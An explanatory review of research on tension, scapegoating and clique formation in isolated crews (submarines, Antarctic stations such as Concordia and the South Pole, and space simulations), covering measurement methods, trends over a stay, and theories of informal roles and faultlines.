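# Tension, scapegoating and subgroups in isolated crews

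## What is an isolated crew, and how do researchers measure friction in one?

An isolated crew is a small group that lives and works in a closed place for weeks or months and cannot readily leave. The main examples are submarine crews, people who spend the winter at Antarctic research stations, and volunteers in simulated space missions on Earth. Psychologists, physicians and anthropologists have studied such groups since at least the early 1960s, largely because navies, polar programmes and space agencies need to know whether a crew will keep working. Much of their evidence concerns what happens to a member who does not fit in when nobody can leave. In most groups that person leaves, as when an unhappy employee resigns, so the others never learn how they would have behaved if the person had stayed for months.

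Some writers on humanity's long-term future would let a small panel of emulated people, meaning hypothetical working copies of human brains run on computers, deliberate for what would feel to them like decades. Nobody can build such a panel today, so crews that must live together for months are among the closest things to it that anyone can study.

### The three settings

Navies screen sailors before they serve on nuclear submarines, which carry around 130 people on patrols that last from weeks to months. A captain can surface to transfer a gravely ill sailor to a ship or helicopter, but that interrupts the patrol and may reveal the submarine's position, so personal dislike is hardly a reason to do it. In a crew of 130, a sailor lives mainly with his own watch and can avoid a particular shipmate in a way that a member of a crew of twelve cannot.

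Antarctic stations are smaller and stay closed for longer. A winter-over is a stay through the months when nobody can arrive or leave, usually by roughly 8 to 30 people for eight or nine months. Palinkas's *On the Ice* draws on data from more than 1,100 Americans who have wintered over since 1963. Vallacher, Seymour and Gunderson's *The Relationship between Cohesiveness and Effectiveness in Small Isolated Groups* describes two inland American stations, Byrd and South Pole, between 1964 and 1972, where groups of 18 to 30 men stayed a full year. They saw outsiders now and then for the first three months, then lived almost wholly indoors for nine, with occasional radio contact and "no possibility of escape" from a bad relationship.

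Much of the recent work comes from Concordia, a French and Italian station on the high Antarctic plateau. It has a winter crew of 12 to 14, and people can reach it only between November and February (Basner, Rennie and colleagues, 2026, *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion*). Aircraft cannot get there once winter begins in February, according to *Passing the torch in Antarctica* from the European Space Agency (ESA), which sends a doctor to Concordia each year to run experiments. The nearest settlement is more than 600 kilometres away, according to the University of Bern's *Lonely and suspicious*, while the International Space Station orbits about 400 kilometres above Earth.

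The American programme requires its winter crews to have a psychiatric examination and turns away anyone with a history of psychiatric disorder. Even so, about 5% of those who go develop symptoms serious enough for a diagnosis, which Palinkas says is no higher than the rate in the general population. He also found that personality and coping style, measured before departure, did little to predict who would be depressed by late winter. Screening keeps out people who are already ill, but it is much less useful for predicting who will get along.

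Leaving an isolated crew is very hard. Two members of a recent Concordia crew left for medical reasons after the first round of measurements, and replacements took their places. In 2026 a South Korean researcher had to leave the Jang Bogo station after threatening colleagues with a makeshift knife, according to Hindustan Times' *Too much time with colleagues can sour social interaction*. These exits followed medical problems or a threat of violence, rather than mere unpopularity.

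Analog missions, which simulate space missions to study the crew, usually involve four to six people and last from a few weeks to a year. Landon, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements*, NASA's review of the evidence on space teams, list the main sites: HERA, a habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston where missions have lasted 30 and 45 days; HI-SEAS in Hawaii; and the NEK chamber in Russia, where the Mars 500 crew stayed for 520 days. Investigators choose volunteers who resemble astronauts, fix the timetable, delay messages from outside and repeat the same mission with new people. They cannot easily reproduce a real crew's inability to leave. Most simulations last between two weeks and three months, and help can reach the crew in an emergency, as Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) note in *Social interactions in isolated, confined,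 and extreme environments*.

The settings also differ in privacy. HERA has no private sleeping quarters, while members of the Concordia crew, who stay far longer, each have their own room. A simulation may therefore be milder than a polar winter in one respect and harsher in another, so it is risky to rank the three settings by isolation and expect tension to follow the ranking.

### Four things that look alike

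Someone who eats alone in the eighth month may be in any of several positions, and the studies do not always say which.

The person may simply have withdrawn from the group by choice. When Palinkas did fieldwork at the South Pole and at McMurdo, a much larger American base on the coast, in 1988 and 1989, people complained to him of constant gossip and a lack of privacy, and they spent as much as 60% of their leisure time alone in their rooms. People who withdraw may even do well. Among 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, about 28% had fewer symptoms such as low mood and irritability at the end of winter than at the start, and these men stood out for their low need for company and low need to express affection.

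A deviant is a member whom the others see as breaking the group's norms, in habits, work or views. Palinkas describes a clear example from McMurdo, where a few members of the search-and-rescue team went up the slopes of Mount Erebus for a weekend. They told no one because the trip broke safety rules, and bad weather delayed their return. The rest of the station ostracised them. The grievance was real, because if the climbers had got into trouble, less qualified people would have had to search for them.

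A dissenter openly disagrees with the group's opinion or decision. Suppose an engineer says at the evening meeting that the station should shut down a generator for repair, but the station leader wants to keep it running until spring. The engineer is a dissenter, though she may also be the best-liked person in the room. Landon and colleagues similarly distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is friction between people. In simulated missions at HERA, task conflict on one day predicted relationship conflict on the next. A researcher who first surveys the crew in late winter might find that the engineer is disliked, but couldn't tell whether the argument or the dislike came first.

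Scapegoating is blaming one member for troubles that have other or wider causes. If stores run short because a supply ship came late, a crew that turns on the storekeeper is scapegoating, but not if the storekeeper lost the inventory. This mistake is easy to make on real stations. Palinkas notes that before computerised inventories, crews often could not find equipment that was somewhere on the station. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know why the stores ran short, which a survey of the crew's feelings cannot show. This is the main reason good evidence of scapegoating is rarer than good evidence of quarrels.

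### How researchers measure friction

Researchers who study isolated crews look at cohesion, meaning the strength of members' ties to one another and to the group's task, and at the hostility that can exist alongside those ties. Social psychologists once defined cohesiveness more broadly, as the sum of the forces that keep a member in a group (Vallacher and colleagues quote it), but that definition is of little use when the weather prevents everyone from leaving.

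Questionnaires are the standard tool. At Concordia, Cantisani and colleagues asked 12 people about loneliness, suspicion of others, cohesion, conflict and their own performance in months one, three, six and nine. Between 9 and 12 people answered, depending on the question and the month. NASA now uses a common set of measures across several sites, in which crew members rate cohesion every day and report any conflict with each crewmate. Before the mission, they also complete a form that measures how much they tend to give answers that make them look good, since people may well play down conflict with crewmates they have to eat with. Basner and colleagues note that memory errors and cultural differences in how people use rating scales can also distort answers. ESA allows researchers at most two hours a week with each Concordia crew member, spread over about eight experiments, so each project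 gets roughly fifteen minutes.

Researchers can also ask leaders to rate a crew, but these ratings can't replace the crew's ratings of itself. Vallacher and colleagues collected both kinds and found them mostly unrelated.

Sociometric nomination gets closer to who likes whom. Each member names the others who fit a description, such as "closest friend". Near the end of the winter, Vallacher and colleagues had the men at Byrd and South Pole do this; most named more than one friend and few named more than five. From the lists the researchers computed a mutual-choice index, the number of pairs who named each other divided by the number of pairs that could have done so:

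mutual-choice index = mutual pairs ÷ [N(N − 1)/2]

N is the number of members who filled in the form. A crew of 20 has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs. If 19 of those pairs chose each other, the index is 19/190, or 0.10.

Whether that score is low depends on the size of the crew. If every member has exactly two mutual friends, a crew of 12 scores 0.18, a crew of 20 scores 0.11 and a crew of 30 scores 0.07. The index also does not reflect how friendships are arranged. In a crew of 20, 19 mutual pairs could link everyone in a single chain, or they could all fall within a group of eight close friends, leaving the other twelve with no mutual friends. Both crews would score 0.10, but only the second has a clique. Vallacher and colleagues recognized the problem and added a measure based on how many members nobody had named.

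The researchers measured hostility with an indirect question. Each man named the colleagues about whom his first impression had changed, and gave his reasons. The researchers then calculated the percentage of the crew who had made a negative nomination and the percentage who had received one. Together, these come closer to measuring scapegoating than anything else in the early studies. If 15 men in a crew of 20 complain and all the complaints are about the same 2 men, the figures are 75% and 10%. If the same 15 complain about 12 different people, the figures are 75% and 60%. The percentages don't show whether the two men deserved the complaints. They also come from a single day in late winter, so they don't show how the complaints built up over time.

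Palinkas used a related technique, the pile sort, with crews at the South Pole. Each person sorts the crew into groups of people who belong together, and a statistical procedure turns the sorts into a map of the crew. It works well for finding subgroups, meaning sets of members who deal mainly with one another, because nobody has to admit to a friendship or a feud.

Some researchers measure friction by observing the crew. Landon and colleagues describe how members of close-knit teams sit nearer to one another, hold eye contact longer and spend more time together outside work, so researchers can study seating and conversation instead of asking the crew questions. Scoring video is slow, and two observers sometimes score the same scene differently. In a closed station, the observer may also be a member of the crew. The ESA doctor at Concordia runs the experiments and spends the winter with everyone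 else. In the study by Basner and colleagues, the doctor rated every crew member after the mission, including himself or herself.

Diaries are more detailed than rating scales. In journals NASA has collected, astronauts on the space station describe irritations that no rating scale would have covered. But a diary gives only one person's side, and researchers usually finish collecting and coding the entries too late to help the crew. Astronauts' regular talks with a psychologist on the ground would probably contain more, but they are confidential.

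The newest method is wearable sensors, which run all day without anyone having to fill anything in. Cantisani and colleagues gave the Concordia crew badges that logged face-to-face contact during four periods over the winter. At the same station in 2015 and 2016, Basner and colleagues used wrist devices that checked once a minute for other devices nearby and could detect a colleague 10 to 20 metres away indoors. Signal strength was a poor guide to distance, so the researchers recorded only whether two people were near each other.

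Wearable sensors leave gaps in the data because people take them off. In the badge study, about 40% of person-days showed no contact, against about 10% for sensors fixed in rooms. The station doctor reported that some members had deliberately left their badges off when they were also avoiding the others. In 2016, two people stopped wearing their wrist devices after four months, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis. The data therefore tend to be sparsest for people who have withdrawn from the crew.

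It is also unclear what physical closeness indicates. Basner and colleagues treat time spent close together as a proxy for cohesion, but in the badge data, members reported less cohesion and more conflict when they had more contact. The sensors give the same reading for two people on the same shift, two friends, and two people arguing. I would trust them to show who was together, but use another source to find out why.

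### Why crews count for more than people

Vallacher and colleagues studied 326 men in 17 groups. For most of the questions in this report, the sample size is 17, because members of one crew share the same leader, cook, winter and quarrels. If twenty men report that their station was tense because the officer in charge was a bully, they are all describing the same leader. To learn whether bullying leaders make crews tense, a researcher needs many crews with different leaders.

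A correlation of about 0.11 is statistically distinguishable from zero by the usual test when there are 326 independent observations, but it has to reach about 0.48 when there are only 17. With so few observations, the weak and moderate effects expected in most of social life will usually go undetected, and those that are detected will tend to look larger than they are. There may be even fewer than 17 independent observations, because all the groups came from two stations, and Palinkas observes that a station's customs carry over to some extent from one year's crew to the next.

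Newer studies measure far more often, but on fewer crews. The badge study followed one crew, and its correlations rest on 48 sets of observations from 12 people measured four times in a single winter. Basner and colleagues studied two crews but changed how the devices worked between them, so a difference between the two winters might come from the people or the equipment. Palinkas compared mood in three South Pole crews, each with a different social structure. Because there was only one crew for each structure, anything else that differed between those winters, such as a bad boss or a broken generator, could explain the difference in mood just as well.

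## How tense do crews become, and does it grow with time?

Many crews grow lonelier, more irritable and more distant from one another as the months pass, but few become openly hostile. Researchers disagree about when the strain is worst and whether confinement itself causes it.

### One winter at Concordia

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the badge study at Concordia by Cantisani and colleagues. The study had four rounds, from month one to month nine of a ten-month stay. In each round, crew members wore the badges for two weeks and then answered questions about that period. Three questions concerned disagreements over work and three concerned personal friction, and the researchers averaged the six answers into a conflict score from 1 to 5. They scored cohesion and members' views of their own performance on the same scale.

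Conflict rose over the winter while cohesion and performance fell. The researchers fitted a straight line to each trend, with slopes of +0.35 for conflict, −0.42 for cohesion and −0.24 for performance. They don't give the unit of time, but it is almost certainly the step from one round of questions to the next, since a monthly fall of 0.42 would have taken cohesion nearly from the top of the scale to the bottom. Over three steps, conflict rose by about one point and cohesion fell by about one and a quarter, which are large changes on a five-point scale. Loneliness, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose by roughly seven points, to a level the researchers compare with moderate social isolation in the general population.

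Two people joined after the first round, so at most ten could answer in all four rounds, and only nine did so for loneliness. Some of the fall in cohesion may also be due to this change in membership rather than the passing of time.

The evidence on suspicion is weaker. The researchers measured ideas of reference (the belief that others are watching or talking about you) and the belief that others intend you harm, each on a scale from 16 to 80. A test across all four rounds found no significant change in either. After seeing a jump on the graph between months three and six, the researchers tested that interval alone. Average scores for ideas of reference rose from 18.5 to 22.4, which they report as significant at p = 0.03. That value fits a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. A two-sided test gives about 0.06. Their straight-line models did show both kinds of suspicion rising, but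 for ideas of reference the range of plausible slopes starts at 0.07, just above zero.

A score of 22 is close to the bottom of the scale, so most members were not very suspicious even in month six. One person scored above 40 on both scales, which counts as severe, but the rise in ideas of reference remained when the researchers left that person out. The scale can't distinguish a false belief from a true one. One item reads "I spent time thinking about crew members gossiping about me", and people at the American stations told Palinkas that gossip was constant. The crew may have begun to talk about one another more, though Cantisani and colleagues interpret the scores as distorted perception.

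The badges logged a contact whenever two people faced each other within about 1 to 1.5 metres. When members had more contact than was usual for them, they reported more suspicion and worse performance, along with the higher conflict and lower cohesion already mentioned. Cantisani and colleagues suggest that close confinement, more than isolation from the outside world, may be what strains a crew. They add that a correlation cannot show what causes what. Contact might wear people down, or lonely and mistrustful people might seek out company that doesn't help them. Someone's job might also bring more contact and more quarrels.

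The researchers report in their results that members' daily contact fell between month one and month nine, but they write in their discussion that interactions "tended to increase across time". They do not discuss this discrepancy. The direction matters because conflict was rising all winter. If contact was falling over the same months, one would expect members to report more conflict when they had less contact, but the researchers found the opposite. Gaps in the badge data may be part of the explanation, because contact would seem to fall if members left their badges off more often late in the winter. But the correlation between contact and conflict depends on the same badge data. The researchers have posted their data, so someone could check. Until someone does, the link between contact and conflict is the least secure of their main findings.

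Their finding that the French and Italian members grew apart is less affected by this problem, since a person who takes off a badge loses contacts with both groups. The researchers added up the hours of contact within and between the two nationalities and adjusted for the number of possible pairs. Members preferred their compatriots, most strongly in month nine. If one country supplied most of the technicians and the other most of the researchers, the work schedule could explain part of this preference. The preference also doesn't show hostility, since people who have spoken a second language at dinner for eight months may find it restful to sit with those who share their first.

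At Concordia, the season also changed as the confinement went on. Daylight was fading in month three, and month six fell in continuous darkness. The crew lived at 3,200 metres, with less oxygen than at sea level. Loss of daylight and low oxygen can both affect sleep and mood, so one winter can't show how much of the change came from being shut in together. Cantisani and colleagues warn against treating this crew's course as inevitable.

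### A simulation without the polar night

Sandal (2001), in *Crew Tension during a Space Station Simulation*, followed three people who spent 135 days in a simulator of the Russian space station Mir in Moscow, at low altitude and without months of darkness. She analysed their communication, had them rate one another, and used questionnaires and interviews. In two earlier simulations for ESA, tension had risen at the beginning, around the middle and towards the end, and Sandal wanted to know whether a third crew would show the same pattern.

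The crew's tension grew over the stay and took a different form at each stage. At the beginning, they competed over who would lead. Around the middle, cohesion dropped and they became aggressive towards mission control. In the final weeks, they quarrelled openly and one member ended up socially excluded. They joked often in the first half of the stay and expressed more negative emotion in the second.

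This differs from the steady rise at Concordia, but the two results may not conflict. A straight line fitted to four rounds of questions can't show three separate peaks. If conflict at Concordia had been fairly high in the first month, eased by month three and climbed again from month six, the line would still have sloped upwards as long as the later months were worse than the first.

One weakness of the three-peak pattern is that it counts quite different events as tension: a contest for leadership, anger at controllers and the exclusion of a crewmate. A researcher who counts all of these will probably find some tension at most points in a long mission. The simpler claim that the second half was worse than the first fits Concordia better. A crew of three is also a special case, since a lasting quarrel between two members puts pressure on the third to take a side.

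Palinkas's South Pole data only partly support the idea that morale is lowest in the third quarter of a stay, because mood there worsened after the midpoint and then stayed poor until the end. Crews aboard Mir and the International Space Station, by contrast, mostly reported stable mood and group climate.

### Does confinement itself cause friction?

Neither the Concordia study nor Sandal's simulation had a comparison group, which matters because people who share an ordinary office also get on one another's nerves. In the 1960s Irwin Altman and William Haythorn, two psychologists at the US Naval Medical Research Institute, ran an experiment that had one. According to NASA's *Studies of Social Group Dynamics Under Isolated Conditions* (1974), a summary of research on confined crews, they shut nine pairs of sailors in rooms 12 feet square for ten days. The sailors were volunteers aged 17 to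 21, just out of boot camp. They had bunks, a table, two chairs, a chemical toilet, a few games and their work equipment, but no mail, radio, watch or calendar, and nobody told them how long the experiment would last. Nine other pairs did the same tasks on the same schedule, but they ate in the mess hall, slept in barracks, could leave the room for ten-minute breaks and had their evenings free after eight.

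The isolated pairs reported more stress than the control pairs. They also did fewer things together as the days went by, while the control pairs kept the same balance of joint and solitary activity. Each isolated man claimed a bed from the outset, and over the ten days he also began to claim a particular chair and side of the table. The control pairs claimed chairs at first but then largely stopped.

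Yet the isolated men were closer to each other than the controls were. They told their partners things as private as they would have told their closest friends, and observers rated them as friendlier and more sociable during comparable free time. They did better than the controls on joint tasks, though slightly worse on a simple individual task. Ten days of confinement therefore produced stress and a wish for personal space, but nothing that looks like general hostility. NASA's summary is inconsistent about emotional symptoms. According to its results, the isolated men had no more of them than the controls, but according to its conclusions, isolation increased them.

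How the men in a pair behaved depended partly on their personalities. Altman and Haythorn had measured each man's dogmatism and his needs for achievement, dominance and the company of others. They matched the men so that, on each trait, both men scored high in a third of the pairs, both scored low in another third, and one scored high and the other low in the rest. Isolated pairs with incompatible needs for dominance kept interacting and guarded their territory, whereas those with incompatible needs for company withdrew from each other. Haythorn (1967), in *Project ARGUS 1967*, a progress report on the Navy's isolation research, wrote that compatibility significantly affected how stressful the men found confinement. But there were only nine isolated pairs, three in each category for any given trait, so the findings about particular traits are based on very little data.

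The experiment also can't show whether the trouble comes from being shut in with the same person or from being cut off from everyone else, a distinction Cantisani and colleagues draw. The isolated pairs differed from the controls in both ways, and they also had no clock and no known end date.

A later Navy experiment varied some of these conditions separately. In *Stress relations in socially isolated groups*, Taylor, Wheeler and Altman set out to confine pairs of men for eight days. Some pairs had separate rooms and others shared one. Some heard instructions and short radio broadcasts, while others heard almost no human voice but their partner's. Half expected to stay for four days and half for twenty. Of all the pairs, 53% gave up early. Two-thirds of those had expected twenty days, which implies that about seven in ten pairs expecting twenty days gave up, compared with about one in three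 of those expecting four. Stress was highest among pairs who expected twenty days and had separate rooms and no contact with the outside.

Strain therefore depends partly on how long people think they have left, so it may differ considerably between two crews on their eighth day. A sailor who couldn't stand his partner could end the experiment, and the dropout rate was high. The pairs who finished had reported little stress and had adjusted to each other. At a closed Antarctic station, pairs who would have dropped out have to stay through the winter.

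In a third Navy study, 56 men lived in groups of two or three for 21 days. Their anxiety rose gradually throughout. They already reported a good deal of hostility towards their partners by the first afternoon, and it did not change significantly over the study. Hostility was higher in quarters with 200 cubic feet of usable space per man than in those with about 70, the opposite of what we would expect if closeness by itself made people quarrel. Most of the men felt little stress, but the few who adapted badly reported much more stress and hostility than the rest. Three weeks may be too short for hostility to build up, but the result is a reason not to assume that a crew whose mood is worsening is also growing angrier with one another.

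### Larger crews with ranks and routines

Submarines are a good place to study whether crew size, rank and a fixed routine help limit tension. Earls (1969) described patrols on American Polaris missile submarines, where about 140 men lived together for about 60 days, largely cut off from the outside world. He reported that a crew could quickly isolate and reject a newcomer who failed to get on with his shipmates. He also noted that submariners re-enlisted at a much higher rate than the rest of the Navy.

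The two observations may be connected. An Antarctic crew is new each year, but a submarine crew keeps many of its members from one patrol to the next. Between patrols, a man who hates the life, or whose shipmates have rejected him, has chances to leave. After several patrols, the remaining crew consists mostly of people who can tolerate the life and one another. If submarine crews do have less friction than polar ones, this sorting could explain it as well as size or rank could. The patrols were also short. At Concordia, suspicion jumped between months three and six, when a Polaris crew would have been home.

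Rank may help to stop quarrels from spreading. Haythorn describes experiments in which provoked participants were more likely to be aggressive after watching someone else act aggressively. When a man they took to be a commander rebuked the first aggressor, others did not follow. A rebuke from an ordinary group member did not have this effect, nor did the aggressor's own expression of regret. In the 21-day study, groups of three reported less anxiety under a senior leader than under a junior one, but pairs reported more.

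Antarctic records allow a rough comparison of military and civilian crew members. Palinkas found that, among the 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, colleagues and supervisors rated the military men higher than the civilians on both work and social compatibility. But having ranks on only one side also caused friction. Navy personnel at McMurdo thought the civilians lacked discipline, and the civilians resented the Navy's rules as rigid and unnecessary.

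Size alone does not seem to protect a crew from tension. In 1991 the winter population of McMurdo, about 200 people, had more depressive symptoms than the much smaller crew at the South Pole. Two years earlier, 48% of the McMurdo winterers interviewed had said they felt more irritable than usual. But depression and irritability are not the same as friction, and the two stations differ in climate, altitude and work. To test the effect of size properly, researchers would have to ask submarine crews and small polar crews the same questions about conflict after the same number of weeks. The evidence in favor of rank is mostly that it helps contain quarrels, and there is much less evidence that ranked crews have fewer of them.

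### How often does it end in violence?

News reports from Antarctica give a darker impression than the questionnaires do. In 2018 one man stabbed another at Russia's Bellingshausen station, and the victim survived. The well-known explanation, that the victim kept giving away the endings of the other man's books, is much less certain than the stabbing itself. Supercluster's *Violence allegations at Antarctic science base reveal shortcomings of psychological testing* takes it from a GQ article.

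In 2025, reports leaked to the South African press accused one of the nine people at SANAE IV, the country's Antarctic station, of sexual harassment and death threats. The crew was due to stay until December. The authorities did not evacuate anyone when the reports appeared, but arranged frequent calls with psychiatrists and counsellors. The accused man took part willingly and wrote the alleged victims a letter of apology. The apology suggests that something serious happened, but it does not confirm each allegation. The dispute was reportedly about a task that depended on the weather. That would fit the view of Jackson, a professor of workplace health psychology, in *The psychology of working in isolated environments* (2025) that small matters such as workload, leisure time or food portions can grow into serious conflicts in confinement.

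John Leach, a survival psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, told Supercluster that people outside should judge such reports carefully, because a complaint may come from a real threat, a misunderstanding or a delusion. In the 1910s the radio operator on Douglas Mawson's Australasian expedition became convinced that his companions were plotting to kill him and sent frantic messages to Australia asking for help. An official could not have told from the messages alone whether he was in danger or ill.

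Jackson and Supercluster both describe serious incidents as rare, but neither gives a rate. Palinkas counted 44 stations that operated all year round at about the turn of the century. If that number has stayed similar, there were about 400 station-winters between 2018 and 2026. Three serious cases from those years are the stabbing at Bellingshausen, the allegations at SANAE IV and the knife threat at the South Korean station in 2026, or roughly one for every 130 station-winters. Stations and national programmes have reasons to keep such incidents quiet, so the true rate is probably higher. Even if it were ten times as high, more than nine in ten station-winters would pass without a serious incident. Leach also points out that most people who winter with the British Antarctic Survey volunteer to go again.

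### Which trends recur

The most consistent trend is that mood declines during the second half of a stay. Palinkas compared four winters at the South Pole, from 1991 to 1994, and found that mood was worse from July to October than from March to June. Among the 657 men of the earlier period, 63% had an increase between early and late winter in symptoms that included feeling irritated and critical of others. Darkness is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Sandal's crew also expressed more negative emotion in the second half, without any polar night. The trend is an average, though, and a sizeable minority of the 657 men improved.

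Crew members also tend to withdraw from one another. The isolated pairs of sailors did so within ten days. At the South Pole between 1992 and 1994, people sought and gave advice less and less as the winter went on. Palinkas thinks that people adapt to a polar winter partly by not leaning on their crewmates, who face the same difficulties and have little support to spare. If so, some of the fall in cohesion that questionnaires measure is a way of coping, and trying to reverse it with compulsory social evenings might make things worse.

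Open hostility is much less predictable. It rose over the winter at Concordia and broke out at the end of Sandal's simulation, but it stayed level during the Navy's 21 days. Sandal's crew excluded one of its three members, but the questionnaires at Concordia were not designed to detect exclusion. Time alone can't explain these differences, because three crews that spent successive winters at the same South Pole station, for about the same number of months, differed in tension and anger all winter.

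## Why do some crews split into subgroups while others hold together?

The three South Pole crews that differed in tension also grouped themselves differently. One stayed a single group all winter, one was looser, and the third split into three cliques. In *Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks*, Johnson, Palinkas and Boster traced the difference to informal roles: who directed the work in practice, who organised the parties, and who made people laugh.

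### Three winters at one station

Every month, crew members rated how much they dealt with each of the others from 0 to 10. The researchers turned the ratings into maps of the crew, drawing a line between two people when the rating was above 4.

To study roles, the researchers took 11 terms, including work leader, social director, peacemaker and clown, from interviews with people who had wintered in earlier years. Members of the three crews then matched their crewmates to these terms. The researchers counted agreement as high if more than about two-thirds of a crew gave someone the same role, and as moderate if between one-third and two-thirds did. Sociologists call the work leader an instrumental leader, who directs the work, and the social director an expressive leader, who keeps social life going.

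The researchers labelled the crews A, B and C. By October, the last month of winter, crew A had formed one group with the station manager in the middle. Palinkas, evidently describing the same crews, counts a core of 16, five people with close ties to the core, and six who were more independent. Crew B was fairly united, with recognisable subgroups.

Year C started the winter as the most united of the three crews but ended it in three cliques of five people each, with six others who belonged to none. The cliques took their names from the parts of the station where they spent their free time: the Library, the Bar and Biomed. Most of the Library group were scientists, while the Bar group were carpenters, plumbers, mechanics and other trades workers.

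Morale was similar in the three crews at the start and fell in all of them as midwinter approached. In year A it fell slightly and began to recover in August, when the sun reappeared. In years B and C it kept falling and picked up only when the station was about to reopen. It fell much further in year C than in year B.

### How roles might hold a crew together

The first part of the explanation is the instrumental leader, the person the crew looks to for direction in its work, who may not be the official station manager. By the end of the winter, everyone in the year A crew named the manager as work leader. Year B also agreed strongly on its manager. Year C did too early in the winter, but by October no one had high agreement, and three people, including the manager, had moderate agreement. If people follow the official manager, nobody has to compete for the position. With three candidates,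 a disagreement about the work can become a contest between their supporters.

Expressive leaders bring a crew together in the evening, which agreement about the work does not do. Year A had three of them, so it would still have had two if one had given up. They organised dinners, card games, sports competitions and dance lessons, and their crew had more activities outside work than either of the others. At least one of the three was a scientist, and all of them had ties to both the scientists and the trades workers, the two sides of the crew's divide.

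In Year C, one crew member organised dinner parties early in the winter and was a main link between the scientists and the trades workers. Around midwinter this person dropped out of most social activities because of harassment, mainly by one crew member, apparently the one whom more than two-thirds of the crew had identified as a deviant. Nobody took over the organising. Over the same months the crew began to split, mainly between scientists and trades workers, even though they largely agreed on who the deviant was.

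The third part is the clown. Trades workers at the station often called the scientists "beakers", usually as a joke, but the division between the two groups has caused conflict in Antarctic crews before. In July of year A, a trades worker whom more than 67% of the crew named as a clown had close ties to both groups. He also linked people within each group, including two trades workers and several scientists who otherwise had few connections. By the end of the winter, the year A crew had also named several other members as clowns. Year B had three clowns with high agreement among the crew, and year C had only one, with moderate agreement.

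Johnson had seen something similar at a salmon-fishing camp in Bristol Bay, Alaska. The 16 Italian boat captains there lived in two bunkhouses and formed two groups, mostly by bunkhouse. In the year of the study, a dispute over fish prices led to a strike that took up two weeks of the four-week season, when a captain could earn more than $10,000 a day. While the captains were idle and losing money, one of them became the camp's jester, and men from one bunkhouse came over to the other to hold a mock funeral for him and bury him in the tundra. He stopped playing the part when the fishing began, but for the rest of the season captains who had caught more than their limit gave him some of the surplus.

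This man was the worst fisherman in the camp and the only captain with no relatives there. A group might well have rejected someone like that, but his willingness to be laughed at may have made him useful instead. The case also shows why Johnson and colleagues attach importance to roles that stay hidden until a group needs them, since nobody studying the camp in the busy weeks before the strike would have identified him as its jester.

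### Testing the explanation

The theory linking roles to cohesion came before the South Pole results. The fishing-camp work was published in 1983, and *The Evolution of Networks in Extreme and Isolated Environment* (Johnson, Boster and Palinkas, 2000) presents the link as a hypothesis that the South Pole study was meant to test. But three crews are too few to test it severely. Even if roles and cohesion were unrelated, ranking the crews by how well their roles worked and by how united they were would give the same order one time in six, because three crews can be ranked in six ways.

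Johnson and colleagues compare the crews on five properties, such as how far people agreed on who held each role and whether a role had more than one holder. Year A scored at least as high as year B on all five, and year C scored lowest on all five. These scores are weaker evidence than five independent measures would be, because they all come from the same nominations by the same people. The data can't show whether a crew with several clowns and a disputed leader would have held together.

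Timing is a bigger problem, because the researchers scored the roles as they stood at the end of the winter, when the crews had settled into their final form. Johnson, Boster and Palinkas (2003), in *Social roles and the evolution of networks in extreme and isolated environments*, treat the leadership finding as the most important. Year C agreed on its leader at the start and disagreed at the end. The disagreement may have split the crew, but scientists and plumbers who no longer spent time together would also be likely to name different leaders. The same objection applies to a clown who links two camps, since nobody can be popular with both once they have stopped mixing.

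The expressive leader is the strongest part of the explanation. Year C's crew already visibly depended on one person in the early months, when it was still united, and that person withdrew because of harassment rather than a general loss of interest in parties. But the withdrawal and the split happened over roughly the same period, and the harassment may have been a symptom of existing trouble in the crew. Palinkas reports that, throughout the winter, the crew with cliques was tenser, angrier and more depressed than the crew with a core. If that includes the first month or two, something was upsetting people in year C while their network still looked the most united of the three.

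Year B also fits the theory poorly, because its members agreed on their work leader and had three recognised clowns, yet the crew still developed subgroups. Those two conditions were not enough to keep a crew together, although they may have stopped the subgroups from becoming cliques.

A fair test would measure crew members' roles in the first month and use them to predict the crew's social structure in the ninth, across at least a couple of dozen crews. Data from stations where a leader had deliberately recruited several people to organise social events would also help. In the meantime, a programme could try giving three people the job of organising dinners, since it would lose very little if the theory is wrong.

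### Faultlines

Another well-known theory starts from who the crew members are, whereas Johnson's concerns what they do once they arrive. In 1998, Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan, two researchers on organisations, proposed that a group is most likely to split when several differences among its members divide it along the same line, which they called a faultline. A faultline can have no effect for years until something activates it, such as a decision that favours one side.

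Imagine a crew of six with three French and three Italian speakers, three scientists and three technicians, and three women and three men. Planners could arrange these differences in two ways:

| Member | Aligned crew | Crossed crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | French, scientist, woman | French, scientist, woman |
| 2 | French, scientist, woman | French, scientist, man |
| 3 | French, scientist, woman | French, technician, woman |
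| 4 | Italian, technician, man | Italian, technician, man |
| 5 | Italian, technician, man | Italian, technician, woman |
| 6 | Italian, technician, man | Italian, scientist, man |

The two crews are equally mixed in language, job and sex. In the aligned crew, a French speaker shares all three with two crewmates and none with the other three. If the crew argues about whether experiments or repairs should come first, the people on each side also share a language and a sex. In the crossed crew, an argument about work puts two French speakers and one Italian speaker on one side, and one French speaker and two Italian speakers on the other. Each member has something in common with four of the other five.

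Sherry Thatcher and colleagues later proposed a way of putting a number on this. Researchers look at every way of dividing the group in two and find the division for which the two halves differ most:

faultline strength = variation between the two halves ÷ total variation in the group

This measure can be applied to the table by coding each attribute as 0 or 1. Three people have each value, so each attribute contributes 6 × 0.5² = 1.5 to a total variation of 4.5. In the aligned crew, a split by language accounts for all of the variation, so the strength is 1. In the crossed crew, a split by language accounts for all 1.5 of the variation in language but only 6 × (1/6)² = 0.17 of the variation in job, because two of the three French speakers and one of the three Italian speakers are scientists. The figure for sex is also 0.17. The strength is therefore (1.5 + 0.17 + 0.17) ÷ 4.5, or about 0.41,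 and no other way of dividing the crew gives a higher figure.

Thatcher and Pankaj Patel combined the results of 39 studies, covering more than 4,000 teams, in a 2011 meta-analysis. Teams with stronger faultlines had more conflict, both over work and between people, and were less cohesive, less satisfied and performed worse. This is far more evidence than exists for the theory of informal roles, but most of it comes from teams whose members could go home at the end of the day. Confinement might make faultlines worse, since people can't escape to friends elsewhere. It might also weaken them, if crewmates get to know one another well enough that job and nationality stop mattering.

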